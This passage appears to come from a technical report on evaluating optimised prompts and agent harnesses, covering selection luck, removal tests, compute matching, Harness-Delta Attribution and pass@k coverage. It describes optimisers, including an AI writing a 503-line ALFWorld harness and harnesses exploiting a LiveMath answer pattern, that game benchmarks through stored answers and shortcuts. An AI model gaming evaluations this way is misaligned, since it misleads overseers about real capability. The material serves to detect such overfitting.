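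A second comparison used 96 new questions on the training topics. The gain was 0.071 on topics with stored answers and 0.154 on topics without them. Lumer and colleagues take this as a sign that the lists slightly reduced performance, but with 48 questions in each group, the difference between the gains is only about 1.3 standard errors.

They also ran a *removal test*, in which the evaluator deletes the suspect part and reruns the system. On 100 held-out questions, the original prompts scored 0.684, the tuned prompts without stored answers 0.731, and the full tuned prompts 0.767. The version without stored answers kept 57% of the gain. However, the interval for the lost part of the gain runs from −0.021 to 0.096, and the interval for the kept part also includes zero. The deletion also removed two worked examples of citations, which may have been useful on their own. Running the shortened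 prompts on the training questions would have been a more direct test, because the stored answers were meant for those questions.

Selection luck can account for much of the 0.123 gap. If all seven versions of the prompts had been equally good, picking the best one on 24 questions would have added about 0.06, by Hu and Tang's formula. Another 0.03 comes from the original prompts, which scored 0.672 on the validation questions and 0.702 on the held-out ones, so the validation gain was measured from a lower baseline.

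Lumer and colleagues repeated the optimisation to get results from three seeds. The held-out gain was positive each time, averaging 0.107, but the difference between the validation and held-out gains ranged from 0.034 to 0.160. They argue that a measure of memorisation would not vary so much, which doesn't quite follow, because each seed produced different prompts, and these may have contained different amounts of stored material. But the three differences have a standard deviation of 0.065, which is about what chance would produce with 24 questions, so the variation needs no further explanation.

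The evidence that the judge caused the gap is weaker. In a separate experiment, the researchers scored each report three times and combined the verdicts, which should reduce the judge's noise. The difference between the validation and held-out gains was 0.049, compared with 0.043 when they scored each report once. Each figure averages only two optimisations, so a small effect is still possible.

Hu and Tang found the same kind of overstatement when they ran GEPA on tasks scored by a fixed rule instead of an LLM judge. After 2,250 evaluations, GEPA's validation scores overstated the gain on Banking77 by 18.8 points with 16 validation questions and by 3.7 points with 256. On a task of sorting questions by type, they overstated the gain by 26.5 points with 16 questions and understated it by 1.9 points with 256. A small validation set is therefore enough to produce a large difference, even when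 the scoring is exact.

Removal tests also work on the optimisation process. When Lumer and colleagues replaced GEPA's separate feedback on links, relevance and support with a single number, the held-out gain fell from 0.075 to −0.021. This suggests that the useful instructions, such as making one claim per citation, came from feedback that identified specific faults, although they again ran only two optimisations for each arrangement.

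### Matching the cost of computing

In a sample of only six questions, the tuned research agent used about 32% more tokens per question than the original. Some of its held-out gain may therefore come from reading more sources, which the original might also have done with a larger budget. An evaluator can check this by running a *compute-matched baseline*, the original system with as much computation as the tuned one. For example, if the tuned system makes five times as many model calls, the original can attempt each question five times and submit its most common answer.

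The rule for combining attempts must be one that users could apply. For example, counting a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeds is fair only if users will have a test that identifies the successful attempt.

Wang and colleagues, whose held-out result on Terminal-Bench was flat, also compared methods there with matched budgets. Letting the model choose the best of five attempts with the original harness gave 72.3%, while revising the harness over five rounds gave 67.4%. Revising the harness worked much better on 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to discover the rules by playing. With 2,000 game actions per run, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it could only refine its play and 77.5 when it could also revise its harness. The budget counted only actions, so the runs that revised the harness may have used more tokens. The model also revised each harness on the same game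 used to score it, so the gain shows adaptation to that game, and the experiment didn't test whether the harness would help on others.

### Harness-Delta Attribution

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, combine removal tests and compute matching to divide a gain on the tuning tasks into three parts. Their method compares the scores of four harnesses:

- *S*(original): the harness before tuning
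- *S*(scaled): the original harness with the tuned harness's computing budget
- *S*(tuned): the tuned harness
- *S*(neutralised): the tuned harness with every detected shortcut disabled

The three parts are:

T = S(scaled) − S(original)

O = S(tuned) − S(neutralised)

G = S(neutralised) − S(scaled)

The total gain is the sum of *T*, the gain that extra computation alone can produce; *O*, the part due to overfitting; and *G*, the remainder, which may include general improvement. A language-model agent proposes how to match the budgets and which shortcuts to disable, and a person reviews both proposals. If the total gain is not statistically significant, the method doesn't divide it into these parts.

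In one example, a small Qwen model solved 13 more of 48 software tasks with a tuned harness than with the original. The tuned harness warned the model whenever its fix added at least 12 lines or deleted at least eight, because successful fixes on the tuning tasks had usually been short. Without this rule, the model solved three fewer tasks, so O = 3. The tuned harness also made 44% more model calls. With a comparable budget, the model solved three more tasks in the original harness, so T = 3. The remaining seven tasks give G = 7. Some of them came from useful additions, such as a message telling the model when an edit had not changed any file.

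Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 settings, each combining one of three optimisation methods, one of 11 models and one of four benchmarks. The gain was significant in 21 of them. The table shows their published percentages averaged by benchmark.

| Benchmark | Settings | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
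| LiveMath (multiple-choice maths) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (finding varied associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software tasks) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |
| All | 21 | 54% | 14% | 32% |

The overall figure of 54% depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. It would have been much lower with more software tasks and fewer household tasks, so it would be a poor estimate for an agent on another benchmark.

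Ding and colleagues call the overfitting share a lower bound, because they can remove only the shortcuts that they find and can separate from the rest of the harness. Any others stay in the neutralised harness and count towards *G*, which is therefore an upper bound on general improvement. This assumes that disabling a shortcut doesn't also damage something useful. If it did, *O* would be too large. The evaluator should also use a new score for the tuned harness, because the score that led to its selection may be high partly by luck, which would inflate *O*.

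### Shortcuts that held-out tasks share

The most extreme harness in the study was for ALFWorld, where an agent has to find and move objects in a simulated home. With the original harness, a very small Qwen model solved none of the 50 tuning games. After tuning, the system solved all 50 without calling the model, because code written by Claude Opus 4.8 made every decision. The 503 lines of code listed the likely locations of 47 kinds of object and contained fixed procedures, such as using the microwave to heat things.

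This harness also solved 93.3% of the held-out games, which included task types and a room absent from the tuning games. A held-out test would therefore have shown almost no gap. All the games run in the same simulator, with similar objects and rules, so the same code works on most of them. The harness is useful for playing more ALFWorld games, but its score gives no information about the language model or about homes with a different layout.

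*O* includes shared shortcuts as well as the question-specific overfitting that a held-out gap can reveal, so an evaluator shouldn't expect the two measures to agree.

LiveMath contains a simpler shortcut. In some questions, one answer option is that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved. This option appears in 21 of the 35 tuning questions and 53 of the 124 held-out questions, and is always correct. All three optimisation methods found this pattern. One tuned harness correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that had this option, but only 22 of the other 71. Once someone has noticed the pattern, they can split the held-out score this way without new runs. Changing the benchmark's format can expose shortcuts nobody has noticed.

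An optimiser may also take a shortcut by using what it learned about a task in training. Ding and colleagues suggest that Claude Opus 4.8 had already learned about ALFWorld this way, which would explain why its code covered kinds of task missing from the tuning games. *Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence that this can happen. In that study, GPT-5 rewrote prompts using only total scores, without seeing individual failures. Compared with full feedback, performance was less than one point lower on two common business tasks, but 35 points lower on a less familiar one that involved scheduling meetings. GPT-5 may have had enough prior knowledge of the common tasks to write good prompts without seeing any failures, though this could be general knowledge of such tasks rather than knowledge of particular test questions.

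### Held-out gains and validation scores

Ding and colleagues also ran the tuned harnesses on held-out tasks. Excluding ALFWorld, the held-out gain was smaller than the gain on the tuning tasks in 13 of 15 settings, and less than half as large in eight. The tuned harness did worse than the original in four settings, including two software settings where the method had assigned the whole gain to *G*. A held-out test is therefore still needed when the remainder is large.

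They then tried choosing the harness by its score on a separate validation set instead of on the tuning tasks. This raised the held-out score in ten of 16 settings and lowered it in the other six. The average improvement was about eight points on ALFWorld and the software tasks, but less than one point on LiveMath, where the validation questions contain the same answer pattern, so a shortcut that exploits it also raises the validation score. Two of the validation sets had only 18 and 24 tasks, so chance would have affected many of the choices.

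When a held-out gain is close to zero, the optimiser may have found a better version and rejected it because of a noisy validation score. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) tests this explanation on prompts that detect toxic text in several languages. In 12 runs, the best rejected prompt appeared to beat the chosen one by an average of 0.021 on the test data. But picking the best of up to 17 prompts by their test scores favours prompts that scored well by luck. The study therefore picked the best prompt on one half of the test data and scored it on the other half, averaging over many splits. The advantage fell to −0.001, so the optimiser's choices had not reduced the held-out gain.

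### Repeating the optimisation

Running a finished prompt several times shows how much its score varies, but not whether the optimiser would find an equally good prompt again. Dumitrescu and colleagues evaluated prompts over five runs and found that the ranking of optimisers could change from run to run. In their main comparison they reused GEPA's published prompts, so their intervals for GEPA leave out the variation between optimisation runs.

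*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses* ran the optimisation three times with GPT-5.6 Sol. The three harnesses had almost the same average score on held-out tasks, between 60.2% and 61.0%, but results on individual benchmarks varied more. Two benchmarks improved in all three runs, while the other three rose in some runs and fell in others. A team that ran the optimisation only once could have reported a gain or a loss on any of those three that another run might have reversed.

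### Losses on harder tasks

A higher average may also hide a loss of ability on some tasks. Kim and colleagues measured this with *pass@k*, the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a system makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeed, the estimate for that task is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The average over all tasks is the system's *coverage*. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate.

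On 100 tasks about criminal charges, the tuned harness raised one model's pass@1 from 18.9% to 44.0%. With 64 attempts at each task, the original harness solved 53 tasks at least once and the tuned harness solved 56. The tuned harness solved seven tasks that the original never solved, but failed on four that the original had solved. Most of the gain in pass@1 came from succeeding more often on tasks that the original could already solve.

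In one HotpotQA experiment with generous limits on model calls and searches, however, the tuned harness beat the original on hard questions at the first attempt but solved fewer of them in 128 attempts. The study's main HotpotQA harnesses did not show this loss. Their published percentages correspond to 29 or 30 of 41 questions solved, against 29 for the original. Kim and colleagues found a more consistent loss when they applied the classification harness to three new datasets. In 64 attempts, its coverage was 6 to 11 points below the original's on all three, although its pass@1 was slightly higher on two of them.

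Whether this matters depends on how people use the agent. Someone who receives a single answer benefits from a higher pass@1. Coverage matters more to a developer who can test many attempts automatically and keep a correct one, or who wants to train a model on successful runs. Either way, the evaluator should report results by difficulty, because a gain on many easy tasks can outweigh a loss on a few hard ones in the overall score.

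### An order of checks

Some checks need only existing records, while others need new runs. The table estimates how many runs each check would take for the research agent, which has 24 training, 24 validation and 500 held-out questions.

| Check | What it can reveal | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sort failures by type, and split scores by difficulty and by any suspicious pattern | Repaired crashes, shared shortcuts, losses on hard questions | No new runs |
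| Read the prompts and code | Stored answers and rules fitted to the benchmark | No new runs |
| Run the original and tuned prompts five times on the validation questions | Selection luck that varies between runs | 240 runs |
| Remove the suspect part and run every question once | Whether that part raised the score, and on which questions | 548 runs |
| Give the original prompts a third more tokens on the held-out questions | Whether extra computation explains the gain | Equivalent of 660 runs |
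| Run both sets of prompts on the held-out questions in a changed format | Reliance on the benchmark's format | 1,000 runs |
| Repeat the optimisation with two new seeds and test the results | Whether the gain recurs | 1,480 runs |
| Make 64 attempts at each of 50 hard questions with both sets of prompts | Lost coverage | 6,400 runs |

The order can change for other systems. If a tuned harness uses ten times as much computation as the original, giving the original the same amount may take more computation than repeating the optimisation.

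A team can stop looking for the cause once every remaining explanation would lead to the same decision. Stored answers, for example, lengthen the prompt and become wrong when the facts change, which is a good reason to delete them whether or not they raised the score. The team should still test the shortened prompts on new questions before using them. The research agent scored 0.036 lower without its stored answers, and 100 questions were too few to tell whether that loss was real.
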